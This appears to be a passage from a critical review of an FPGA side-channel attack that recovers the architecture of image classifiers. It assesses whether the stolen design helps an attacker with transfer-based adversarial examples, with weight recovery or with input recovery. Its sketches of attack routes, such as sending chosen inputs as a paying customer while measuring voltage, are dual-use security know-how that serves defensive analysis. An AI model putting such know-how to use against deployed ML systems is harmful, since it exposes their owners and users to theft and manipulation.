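The recovered network's top-1 accuracy was more than a fifth lower than the original's, but its top-5 accuracy was only slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that starting from the stolen design would greatly reduce an attacker's work.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare the recovered design with what the attacker could have had without the theft, such as a public network or one that a competent engineer designed in the time the attack took. The target was a version of a network that anyone can look up.

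The incorrect stride of 2 in the third convolutional layer may explain much of the lost accuracy. With the usual padding, it shrinks that layer's output from 13 × 13 to 7 × 7. After the last pooling layer, the fully connected layers then receive 3 × 3 maps instead of 6 × 6, a quarter as many values. Zhang and colleagues did not correct the errors one at a time, so this is a guess. If it is right, an attacker could recover most of the lost accuracy by trying a stride of 1, the sort of adjustment designers make anyway.

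### Does the architecture help to fool the model?

Researchers often justify architecture attacks by saying that they make adversarial examples more effective. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier attack on graphics processors in which knowing the architecture, even with a few layers wrong, raised the success rate by more than 50% over that of an attacker who knew nothing. They expect a similar gain from their own attack but did not test it.

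How much an attacker gains from knowing the target's architecture depends on how well the attack works without that knowledge. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments, a substitute with the target's architecture did about ten percentage points better than the next best substitute. Knowing only the architecture's family improved Oh and colleagues' results by just 3.5 points.

Attacks made without this knowledge have since improved. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests adversarial examples made with a single known network on a range of other architectures, including vision transformers, which process images with the type of network used in language models. With ResNet-50 as the known network, the new method fooled the targets 89.9% of the time on average, up from 83.4% for the best earlier method. At that success rate, learning the architecture can add at most about ten points.

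Other features of the substitute may matter more than an exact match with the target's architecture. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines several substitutes and reports that including different broad types of architecture matters more than which architecture is chosen within a type. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares ordinarily trained substitutes with ones trained to resist adversarial examples. The resistant substitutes produced examples that transferred better, both when the substitute and target were of the same type and when one was a convolutional network and the other a vision transformer. An attacker can train a substitute this way without knowing anything about the target's layers.

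These success rates may be too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a common test, which uses an unprotected ResNet-50 as the substitute, can overestimate how well adversarial examples transfer. If attackers who don't know the architecture do worse against well-defended models, knowing it could still help there. But for ordinary image classifiers, making adversarial examples is a weak reason to steal the architecture.

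### The architecture as a step towards weights and inputs

The architecture is more valuable to an attacker who wants the weights, but it has to be correct for that purpose, so a score above 90% gives little assurance. Zhang and colleagues wrongly inferred a 3 × 3 filter for AlexNet's second layer. An attacker who relied on it would look for nine weights per filter and input channel instead of 25, and would pair most of them with the wrong inputs.

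Zhang and colleagues point out that published attacks on weights assume the attacker can feed inputs to the device, which their attacker, a neighbour on a shared FPGA, cannot do. If the victim sells predictions, the neighbour might overcome this by becoming a customer and sending chosen inputs while measuring the voltage.

The method of Etim and colleagues for recovering inputs assumes that the attacker knows the circuit, so even a perfect list of layers would not be enough. The same VGG-19 can run on many different circuits, each with its own pattern of power use.
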